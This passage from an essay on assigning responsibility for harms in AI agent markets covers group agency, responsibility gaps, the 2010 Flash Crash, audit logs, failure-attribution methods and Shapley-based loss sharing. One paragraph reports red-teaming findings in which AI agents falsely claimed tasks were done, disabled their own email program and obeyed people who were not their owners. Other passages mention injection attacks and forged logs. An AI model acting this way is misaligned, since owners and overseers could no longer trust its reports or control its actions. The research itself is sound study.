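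Conversability is a useful test for AI collectives, but it is easy to apply it to a component instead of the collective. A component built on a language model will discuss right and wrong fluently. This is evidence about the collective only if the discussion can change what the collective does. Even if a reader persuaded component C that withdrawn filings deserve a warning, the market's table would still have no column for warnings.

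### Why rational components need not form one agent

Many people working on AI safety once assumed that a system of rational AI agents would itself behave as a single agent with a single goal. Drexler devoted a chapter of his 2019 report on AI services to this assumption and called the case for it "extraordinarily weak".

The assumption draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, its utility. Drexler points out that this is a very weak constraint, since an agent that never acts, or acts only once, satisfies it. A translation service can draw on vast knowledge and still have no aim beyond translating the text it is given. We can therefore infer little from a component's rationality about whether it has any larger goal to contribute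 to a collective.

Even when components have goals, there is no standard way to combine those goals, and rational agents can together produce a result that all of them dislike. Suppose two components sell to the same customer. Each can check its work at a cost of 3, and each check raises the income of both by 2. Whatever the other does, a component is 1 worse off if it checks. So neither checks and both gain nothing, although each would gain 1 if both checked. A single agent in charge of both would have made them check.

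Drexler's most basic objection to treating the collective as one agent is that a customer can take one agent's proposal to its competitor for criticism, which would be impossible if the two were one entity. This also matters for conversability, because a market of rivals has no one who could receive a complaint about the whole.

These arguments show that a system of rational agents need not be one agent, but not that it won't become one. Drexler concedes that evolution built powerful agents out of lesser cognitive systems. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) lists the accidental formation of a "super-agent", with goals that none of its members has, as a key safety problem. A market that copies profitable components and deletes the others also exerts evolutionary pressure, so an investigator can't rule out a super-agent just because nobody designed one.

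Drexler's components are mostly narrow, whereas Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, considers populations whose members are general agents. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, likewise expect that AGI may arrive through societies of agents. Individual members of Ngo's populations are also candidates for blame, because a sufficiently capable member might one day meet the conditions for moral agency even if the population did not.

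It also makes the members harder to count. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson doubted that there is a sharp boundary between one AI and many, but suggested some ways to make the distinction clearer. One is to ask whether two groups of computers would both go on pursuing goals if every cable between them were cut. Another is to ask whether one part has reason to hide its plans from the other. The four firms' components count as several agents on both tests. A thousand copies of one model working for one company count as many agents on the first test but probably as one on the second, because they have no reason to hide their plans from one another.

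### A company's team, an operated market and an open market

The clearest case is a team of AI agents that all belong to one company, because the company is already a group agent, with managers who can hear a complaint and change what the team does. As companies give AI agents more of their work, some companies may become what *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, calls mixed groups, with both people and AI systems as members. Investigators can hold such a company responsible without first deciding whether its AI agents had formed a group agent of their own.

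That further question is hard to answer for the swarms of 2026. Baronchelli's essay *AI: the swarm is here* describes agents that pooled their memory, discoveries and work, and calls this collective cognition, which does not require the collective to be conscious. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) analyses a collective whose agents recognised offices, followed shared conventions and issued instructions in the name of a common interest. This collective was more organised than a crowd, but it had no unified procedure for forming decisions and no mechanism through which anyone could hold it responsible. One agent, PHASEONE, did much of the coordinating but was not the author of the project. The paper warns that people looking for a culprit may settle on such a visible leader. In a company's team, the orchestrator is the most likely to be wrongly blamed in this way, which would draw attention away from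 the people who set the team up.

List identifies three kinds of role through which individuals who act knowingly and willingly share responsibility for what a group agent does. Managers and representatives carry out its actions, directors and owners authorise them, and founders or institutional designers shape how it decides. Their shares may not add up to full responsibility, so List would blame the company as well. Courts have their own doctrines for finding a company at fault when no employee is seriously at fault.

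A market operator is usually a company and therefore a group agent, but the market it runs usually isn't. Sellers want high prices, buyers want low ones and the operator wants fees, and no procedure turns these aims into a common goal. The operator can still deserve blame for how it designed the market. In the four-firm case, it supplied a table that could not show that a filing had been withdrawn. Investigators can assess this fault in the operator's conduct without supposing that the market decided anything.

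A market comes closer to being an agent if the operator rewards it for a single result, as in the cloud task from *Economy of Minds*. Describing that market as trying to cut the cost of moving data helps predict what it will do. By List's definition it may be an agent, but only in the way that a thermostat is. It cannot judge whether cutting that cost is right, so the blame goes to whoever chose the reward.

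An open market with no operator is the hardest case. Components meet, trade and part, and nothing tracks or steers the whole. Such a market is closer to the pedestrians than to a company, so only its individual members can be blamed. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks a mixture is more likely, in which a few platforms govern their own agents tightly and nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Each side of a trade between platforms would then have an operator to question, but no operator would have authority over the trade itself.

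### When nobody is responsible: voids and the rules that exclude them

Even if the collective is not an agent, its members may all be blameless. In 2011, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees used the term "responsibility void" for cases where several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. Their paper *Voids or Fragmentation* gives the example of two friends who forgot to agree on a meeting place. They could meet at either of two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither had an option that would have made it less likely.

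The owners of components B and D were in much the same position as the friends. B could list filings oldest first or newest first, and D could keep the first entry or the last. Two of the four combinations select the corrected figure, and the other two select the withdrawn one. If neither owner can find out what the other does, both are guessing. But D's owner had published its rule, and A's owner, who hired both firms, could have made the error less likely by comparing their specifications. The void is therefore smaller than it first appears.

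Pettit thought the discursive dilemma also produces voids, since all the judges may oppose the verdict that their votes produce. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that such conclusions are hasty. A judge who answers yes to one question helps to produce the verdict, and could have answered no. Whether the judge is therefore responsible depends on whether a dishonest answer counts as a reasonable alternative. List credits Hein Duijf with the more general caution that anyone who claims to have found a void is relying on some theory of responsibility, so the right response may be to revise the theory's standard for individuals before blaming a group.

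Some decision rules do exclude voids. Under a dictatorship, one person can force any outcome and so is responsible for whatever happens. Braham and van Hees proved that a rule without a dictator can exclude voids only if it allows responsibility to be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits its votes equally among three candidates: Ben and Alice, who are social choice theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie in Ben's favor. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie shares responsibility for hiring a man but not for hiring a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both features. An agent market has no such chair unless the orchestrator serves as one.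 At best, B's owner is responsible for the order of the filings, C's for the missing note and D's for the rule on duplicates.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter standard, on which people are responsible only if they could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Under this standard, often nobody is responsible when people act at the same time, but making them act in turn can help. Suppose Ann, Bob and Charles will be disqualified from a dance contest unless a man and a woman from their team wear the same colour. If all three choose without knowing the others' choices and neither man matches Ann, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses last, sees what the men are wearing and matches neither, only she is responsible. If Ann chooses first and neither man matches her, both men are responsible, and each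 can blame the other.

The order in which agents act doesn't always settle who is responsible. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor can do nothing, but the board could not have saved the prisoner alone either. Neither is responsible under the strict standard, which requires that an agent could have prevented the outcome alone.

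*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to assign responsibility when no agent is directly responsible for a harm. In its example, two factories each hold 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish in a river. Factory A decides first and dumps its load. A could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, since B might have dumped anyway, and B can't save them once A has dumped. But if A had held back, B alone would have decided whether the fish lived, and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fish's death. When a fixed number of agents act once each, in order, repeating this reasoning always leads to a responsible agent, provided the harm was avoidable.

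The result assumes that each agent sees every earlier move. In the four-firm case, the components act in the order B, C, D, A, but D can't tell from C's table that B sent a withdrawn filing. An operator could require each component to pass on a full record, but nobody can impose that requirement in an open market.

### Is somebody always answerable for deploying the system?

A deflationary reply is that people deployed each machine in the market, expecting to profit from it and accepting the risk. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cover it. In 2022, Peter Königs challenged those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad. List believes in these gaps but agrees that unpredictability alone does not excuse a manufacturer or operator.

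Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, also thinks that AI needs fewer special rules than List proposes. List would permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take responsibility instead. Da Silva thinks that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that transferring liability works only by applying norms of group responsibility that we already have good reason to accept.

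The reply is convincing for a company's team of agents. The company chose to run them and can explain why, so it is to blame if it took too few precautions. The reply also works fairly well for an operated market, where the operator is responsible for the rules and the deployers are responsible for their components.

In an open market, questioning deployers can help explain a harm, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. Each deployer can be asked why it released a component into a network whose combined behaviour nobody could predict. It may truthfully answer that it tested the component, the task was harmless and thousands of others did the same. If releasing the component was careless, it was only slightly careless, and no more so if the network later lost $10 million than if it lost nothing. Nobody deployed the combination that did the damage. The proposal to license high-stakes systems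 has the same problem, because an open market has nobody to apply for a licence for the whole network.

Königs asks why this would be bad. The injured readers could receive compensation without anyone being blamed. One reason is that who gets blamed affects what firms do. List warns against letting people escape liability by delegating risky decisions to AI and then pleading that "the algorithm did it". If harms from a company's team count as the company's fault and harms from an open market count as accidents, a firm with a risky task has a reason to split it up and buy the parts from strangers.

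## Reconstructing what happened

When a firm splits a risky task among strangers, each of them holds only part of the evidence. In the case of the false financial report, B's owner has a log of the filings B sent and D's owner has a log of D's arithmetic, but neither has to show its log to the other. An investigator must combine these records before questioning anyone. Financial regulators have done this work the longest, because they have had to explain sudden price falls in markets where many firms' programs trade with one another.

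### The records an investigator needs

Researchers who debug AI agents have a good idea of what a usable record contains. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of three agent systems. For every step, they stored which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced, and its raw exchanges with any tools it used. They also kept the agents' prompts and configurations. Unlike a system with one owner, a market also needs a record of payments and a job number that every firm attaches to its part of the work.

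| Record | Use in the newsletter case |
|---|---|
| Identity, version and owner of each component | Establishes which firm ran the rule that kept the first of two entries |
| Messages with times from synchronised clocks | Establishes whether B had both filings before D began its analysis |
| Prompts and other inputs | Establishes what A asked D to do, and what D could see about the withdrawn filing |
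| Tool calls and their results | Establishes which database B searched and what came back |
| Payments | Establishes who hired whom, for which service and at what price |
| Shared job number | Connects four firms' logs to the same $500 report |

Firms that log only their own part lose much of the evidence needed to reconstruct what happened. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that each agent stamps events with its own clock, so the order of events across agents is uncertain. Separate systems may also use different formats and delete their data after different periods. Their logs often record an effect, such as a call to another firm's software, but not who authorised it. Solozobov rated four types of decision system on whether they produce six kinds of evidence without extra equipment. Fixed-rule systems produced five of the six, while systems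 of AI agents that delegate to one another produced none, although extra logging could partly supply two. These ratings are one researcher's judgement of typical designs and are not based on measurements.

Even a full log contains only what a component received, which may be wrong. D's log would hold the overstated revenue figure, properly stamped and stored, with nothing to distinguish it from a true one.

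Investigators also need to check an agent's own account of its work. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing and trying to break AI agents that had email, chat, file storage and the ability to run commands. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine contradicted the report. One agent disabled its email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agents could also rewrite their own memory and instructions, so the files an investigator finds may differ from those in use when the harm occurred.

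The same study found that unsafe practices passed from one agent to another and that agents obeyed people who were not their owners. It also points out that responsibility spreads when agents trigger one another, which makes it harder to trace an action through logs. The last agent's log may identify only the agent that prompted it, while the person who started the chain appears in another agent's log or in none. A name in a chat doesn't prove who gave an instruction either, because some of the agents were vulnerable to impersonation. The study therefore separates displayed identity from verified authority. The researchers were looking for failures, so their cases show that these failures happen, but not how often. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the chains were shorter than they might be in a busy market.

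### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large companies, was 998.5 points below the previous day's close, a fall of about 9%. It ended the day down 3.2%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. Their staff published this sequence of events, in New York time:

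1. Prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm, buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had dropped to less than half their early-morning level.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
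3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then started selling them on. Their trading raised the market's volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell about 3%.
4. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell a further 1.7%.
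5. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose.
6. Meanwhile many firms' systems had stopped trading in individual shares. Some sell orders found no buyer except at placeholder prices as low as a cent. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from where they had just been, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

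The fund's program and the four firms' components all did what their specifications required. Selling 9% of volume was harmless while volume measured how many people wanted to buy, but became dangerous when the volume came from programs passing the same contracts around. Within the previous twelve months, the fund had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and with attention to price, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the program finished in about twenty minutes.

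The final report appeared on 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Share trading was harder to reconstruct than E-mini trading because it was spread over many exchanges and brokers, whose records had different formats and no common customer identifier. The E-mini traded on one exchange, which recorded the account behind every trade.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) used those records for a more exact study, covering every E-mini trade from that day and the three days before it. It found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. An earlier version of the paper concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made the volatility worse. An investigator who looked for a program that malfunctioned at 2:45 would have missed much of what happened, because ordinary behaviour had a different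 effect in a market with few buyers.

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before anyone could trade against them. According to the CFTC, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them with it, so other traders saw a supply of contracts that was not for sale. On 6 May these orders were worth up to about $200 million and made up between a fifth and nearly a third of all visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

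The 2010 report on the flash crash did not mention Navinder Sarao, who was later charged with spoofing. Records of completed trades, like those Kirilenko and his co-authors used, cannot expose spoofing, because the spoofer cancels the deceptive orders before they become trades. An investigator has to suspect spoofing and obtain the cancelled orders as well. For a market of AI agents, the equivalent would be keeping records of rejected bids and abandoned requests along with finished jobs.

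How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still disputed. The CFTC's head of enforcement held him at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) examined the exchange's order records and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. In their simulation, the fund's sale and the weak market were enough to produce a crash without spoofing. Sarao had also used similar orders on many days when no crash followed, and on 6 May he stopped his program just before the steepest fall.

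The exchange defended the mutual fund, noting that the fund's sales made up less than 9% of E-mini trading while its program was running. That percentage is weak evidence either way, because a modest sale can have a large effect when other programs react to it. Sarao's guilty plea established that he had deceived other traders, but not how the market would have moved without him, and the events of that afternoon can't be rerun to find out.

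### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Within weeks of the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of all orders for American shares and share options. The resulting Consolidated Audit Trail records each order, along with any changes or cancellation, from the customer through every broker and exchange that handles it. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of a national standard. Codes link the same customer's orders at different firms, so regulators don't have to match accounts by hand.

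The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges dismissed their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting only in June 2020, ten years after the crash. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the industry would spend $2.4 billion to set up the system and $1.7 billion a year to comply with it. The central database alone had a budget of about $250 million for 2025, several times what its planners had expected. Firms then disputed who should pay, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the cost. Critics also objected to storing so much personal data in one place, and the SEC dropped the requirement to report individuals' names, addresses and years of birth.

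The database would still not contain the first part of the Flash Crash, because it excludes futures. Anyone investigating a similar event would have to combine its data with the records of the futures exchange, which a different regulator oversees. Investigators of an agent market would have the same difficulty wherever a chain of components crosses from one operator's platform to another's.

In some ways the SEC had an easier task than an agent market's operator would. It could compel every broker to report, and an order has only a few standard fields, whereas components exchange instructions in ordinary language, long documents and computer code, much of it confidential. The operator should find it easy to get agreement on a job number and synchronised clocks before the market grows, but agreeing on who may read the prompts will be harder. One proposal for oversight in advance is to require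 agents to carry a verifiable identity.

### Which agent failed, and at which step

An investigator who has the joined log may still have to search hundreds of steps, and researchers have been testing whether AI can find the decisive one. They usually start with Who&When, a dataset from 2025. *FALAT* (2026) describes it as containing 184 failed runs from 127 systems of AI agents, with human annotations of the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the original tests, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in only 14.2%.

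*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raised these figures to 72.3% and 52.7%. The method first maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones. It then marks steps that may have violated the task and traces where each error came from and whether later steps adopted or corrected it. Finally, a language model compares the candidates and picks one. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. DeFA correctly chose step 16, although the wrong number appeared only at step 19.

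A newer method, from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), works backwards from the final result through the handoffs between agents. It was more accurate than ten other methods on two datasets, and in the main tests it used 66–90% less text than the most accurate of those ten. DeFA was not among them, so the two results don't show which method is better.

Tracing where information came from does not show which agent got it wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the mistake. The paper's method examines selected handoffs and checks whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. Adding these checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage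 points, whereas the map of dependencies alone gave mixed results. In the newsletter case, such a check would focus on the handoff from C to D, where D received accurate figures but not the information that one filing was no longer valid.

These methods depend heavily on what the log contains. Chen and colleagues found that adding the agents' inputs and configurations to logs of their outputs raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from about 17% to 30%. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. In an agent market, the owner of A would normally see only the other components' outputs.

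### What the benchmark scores measure

Scores are much higher when researchers plant the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by exactly replaying the successful beginning of a run and then inserting one error, so the correct answer is known. DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of 300 text runs from this set. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 90.86% on all the text runs with a small program that compares words and letter sequences. The same method found the right step in 27.06% of cases when it was trained and tested on natural failures.

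*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains part of the difference. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier found 95–100% of the faulty steps by reading the agent's reasoning at each step separately. Because it could not compare a step with the rest of the run, it must have relied on something about the wording of planted errors. In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning also stopped after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained AI judges on such runs. The judges scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. For similar reasons, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports scores as the improvement over a guess based only on a step's position.

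A high score on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that a method could settle a dispute between firms. Even the method with the best of these results, 52.7% on Who&When, names the wrong step nearly half the time. Such a method is useful to a developer who can easily test each suggestion, but a court could not rely on it.

The correct answer also depends partly on definitions. Chen and colleagues assign the failure to a later checker if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If the agent market had required A to check for withdrawn filings, this rule would move the decisive step to A, even if all four components did the same things. People who independently annotated the runs in that study agreed fairly well about which agent was responsible, but less well about which step was. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the search for one fixed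 answer, because a failure can have several reasonable interpretations.

### Audita: signed records, duties and replay

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, try to produce a finding that would survive a hostile dispute. They treat the evidence and the causal analysis as one problem, since an accurate analysis of a forged log is worthless. Their system handles an incident as follows:

1. During normal operation, every agent signs each message with a cryptographic key. The message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have.
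2. The system seals the messages in batches, so that anyone can detect a later change or deletion.
3. After an incident, the operator defines the harmful outcome, and the system gathers every verified message that leads to it.
4. It discards commands whose intended effects never reached the outcome.
5. It tests what would have happened without each remaining message, or with a required action that somebody omitted, and gives each participant a score from 0 to 1 for its causal involvement.
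6. It reruns the events with each proposed cause changed, and reports only those causes that pass this test.
7. It checks separately whether each participant broke a duty that was on record beforehand.

Du and Chen first tested Audita on AI agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's scores were from the true ones. The average error was 0.589 for an AI judge reading the log, 0.223 for the best competing method and 0.170 for Audita, or 0.159 for a version of Audita without access to the correct answers. In 95–98% of the harmful cases, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, so a judge that names only one agent was bound to score them inaccurately.

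Du and Chen then simulated robot incidents with structures taken from 42 public accident records. Audita identified the responsible parties without error. In 300 accidents with no culprit, it blamed nobody, whereas the AI judges named someone every time, even though their instructions allowed "none" as an answer. This is a serious weakness in a judge for agent markets, where some losses may have no culprit. Audita's perfect score deserves less weight, because Du and Chen define the true answers with the same theory of causation that Audita applies. The score shows that the system calculates correctly, but it does not show whether courts should accept the theory.

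When the researchers attacked the records, forged messages framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts on an unsigned log but had no effect on the signed version. Attackers with valid keys were harder to stop. In 600 simulated incidents, they arranged their own conduct so that an innocent participant became a genuine cause of the harm. Audita recorded that participant's involvement but never found that they had broken a duty, and it identified the attackers.

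The four firms' omissions would probably all count as causes, but no firm had a recorded duty to mark or reject withdrawn filings, so Audita would find no breach. If C had such a duty, the same events would put C's owner at fault. Du and Chen found that changing only the standard of duty reversed 69.8% of the findings of fault in their tests. Whoever writes the market's duties therefore decides much of who will be found at fault before any incident occurs.

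Audita also needs conditions that few markets could offer today. Exact replay requires the original models, settings and random choices. If another company hosts the models, replay gives only statistical results. Audita also can't detect coordination outside the signed channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside it, Audita did not wrongly assign responsibility to anyone, but it missed part of the responsibility. The computing time doubles with each additional candidate cause and exceeds one second at about eight candidates. The Who&When runs are plain logs that nobody can rerun. On these, a reduced version of Audita found the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the AI judges. All the evidence so far comes from simulations and small experimental systems, and none from a working market.

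### A complete record and a causal explanation

A log records what happened and in what order, but an explanation also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which logs cannot show directly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it.

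Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate the danger of ignoring base rates with data on attacks against AI agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful content arrived in a response from an outside service. This doesn't show that such services are the weak point, because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the content that way. After adjusting for other differences between the tasks, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether the route made any difference. An investigator might make the same mistake by blaming component B because it was involved in most bad reports in a market, when it was involved in most reports of any kind.

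They propose an experiment in which the investigator saves the agent's complete working state at some point in the run, changes only the suspected part of its history and lets the agent continue. If the failure disappears, and repeated runs confirm this, that is evidence that the suspected part mattered.

The saved state has to be complete, which can be difficult to ensure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state, with the same starting seed for random numbers, always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and the differences vanished once the researchers stored that too. Copies can therefore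 agree with one another without matching the real events. The differences never changed the final result in this test, which used a fixed program in place of a language model, so their importance for real agents is unknown.

Replaying the newsletter case would require four firms to preserve the exact versions of their components and run them together for the investigator. The replays should confirm that a change to any one firm's part would have corrected the report, but they would not determine how much of the $10 million loss each firm is responsible for.

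## Dividing causal responsibility among the components

An investigator who knows what happened still needs a rule for dividing the $10 million loss among its causes. The usual test for causation cannot supply one. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of an American torts casebook, calls it the but-for test. All four owners in the newsletter case meet this test, so each counts as a cause of the readers' whole loss, and the four effects add up to $40 million.

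*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting when developers test an AI agent's steps one at a time. If two steps cause a failure only jointly, each looks fully responsible when tested with the other left in place. Benchmarks for finding faulty steps avoid this by counting only the earliest such step, a rule that *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats as a convention. In the newsletter case, this rule would assign the entire loss to B only because a search has to come before an analysis.

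### When the but-for test misses a cause

The opposite error occurs when components duplicate one another's mistakes. Suppose instead that B, C and D each look up the manufacturer's revenue independently, and A reports growth if at least one of them finds growth. All three suppliers use the withdrawn filing, and A publishes without checking. The loss now occurs if A publishes unchecked and at least one of B, C and D sends the overstated figure.

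A passes the but-for test because the loss would not have happened without its act. B fails the test because the figures from C and D would still have misled A without B's act, and C and D fail for the same reason. Each supplier could truthfully tell a court that its own error made no difference, even though A could not have caused the loss without at least one of them.

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measured how often one-at-a-time testing fails in such cases. The experiment simulated agents that handle problem payments while messages between the payment systems arrive late, twice or never. In 70 runs, Sharma planted two faults, either of which was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time identified a cause in none of these runs. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss succeeded in all 70.

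When Sharma did not plant the causes, only 5.6% of the runs with losses from faulty messages had no single repair that helped. That rate comes from a simulator and from agents that follow fixed procedures, without language models. Duplicated errors could be more common in an agent market, where several components may run on the same model and share its mistakes.

Sharma's successful search would still give an incomplete answer in the rearranged newsletter case. Fixing A alone is the smallest repair that prevents the loss. This advice is useful to the four firms, but it leaves out the three suppliers.

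### The NESS test

Richard Wright's *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) proposed a test that includes them. Under this test, known as NESS, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply the test to B, the investigator looks for a set of things that actually happened and were together enough to produce the loss. A's unchecked publication and B's overstated figure form such a set. Without B's figure the set is no longer enough, so B is a cause. What C and D did is irrelevant, because their acts are outside the set.

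C and D pass in the same way, and A passes in all three sets. The test still excludes components that did not contribute to the outcome. If a fifth component had drawn the report's cover, any sufficient set that included it would still be sufficient if it were removed.

*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to the philosopher J. L. Mackie and to Hart and Honoré, whose test was largely identical. Thompson borrowed Hart and Honoré's test to answer the excuse that somebody else would have done the same. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on theirs.

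Courts have also found the but-for test too narrow. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered whether insurers had to pay businesses that lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many policies covered losses from disease only within a certain distance of the premises, typically 25 miles. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its restrictions even without the local cases. The court rejected this argument and held that every COVID-19 case in the country by the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it, although no single case was necessary or sufficient. A business therefore had to show only one case within the distance its policy covered.

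The NESS test can explain this result. If some smaller number of cases would have been just enough to cause the restrictions, each case was a necessary part of some set of that size.

The insurers had also asked the court to weigh the local cases against the far more numerous ones elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court called that approach unworkable and unreasonable. It didn't need to weigh them because it was interpreting insurance contracts under which one local case was enough, but dividing $10 million among four firms requires weighing each firm's contribution. The NESS test gives only a yes or no for each firm, so it treats A, without which there would have been no loss, the same as B, one of three interchangeable suppliers.

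### Shapley shares of the $10 million

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced the degree of responsibility, which turns a yes-or-no judgment about causation into a number. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is how many other things would have to change before a given cause made a difference. A's conduct made a difference as things stood, so its degree is 1. B's would have made a difference only if C and D had both behaved differently, so its degree is 1/3. The four degrees rank the firms sensibly, but they add up to 2, so they can't be used directly as each firm's share of the bill.

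The Shapley value does divide it. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a fair way to share out gains that people produce together, and researchers now also use it to share out losses. The calculation has three steps:

1. List every order in which the four components could join, one at a time. There are 24.
2. In each order, charge the whole $10 million to the component whose arrival first makes the loss occur.
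3. Average each component's charges over all 24 orders.

In the rearranged case, the loss occurs as soon as A and at least one supplier are present. If A joins second, third or last, a supplier is already there and A triggers the loss. This happens in 18 of the 24 orders, so A's share is 3/4. In the other six orders A joins first, and whichever supplier joins next triggers the loss. B, C and D each do so in two orders, so each has a share of 1/12.

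| Component | But-for test | NESS test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | Passes | 1 | 3/4 | $7.5 million |
| B | Fails | Passes | 1/3 | 1/12 | $0.83 million |
| C | Fails | Passes | 1/3 | 1/12 | $0.83 million |
| D | Fails | Passes | 1/3 | 1/12 | $0.83 million |

The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let v(J) be the loss that occurs when only the group J acts, and let n be the number of components. A component's share is the sum, over every group J that excludes it, of |J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n! × [v(J plus the component) − v(J)]. The bracketed term is the change in loss when the component joins J, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J arrive before the component.

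In the original newsletter case, the loss required all four omissions, so whichever component joins last completes the loss. Each component is last in six of the 24 orders, so each firm owes $2.5 million. A published an unchecked report in both versions, but its bill triples to $7.5 million in the revised version because its suppliers became interchangeable.

### What the shares assume

The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a loss that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, parties that contribute equally pay equally, a party that contributes nothing pays nothing, and the shares for two separate losses can be added together. These properties make it attractive for dividing a loss by causal contribution, but they don't settle whether a firm should pay on that basis.

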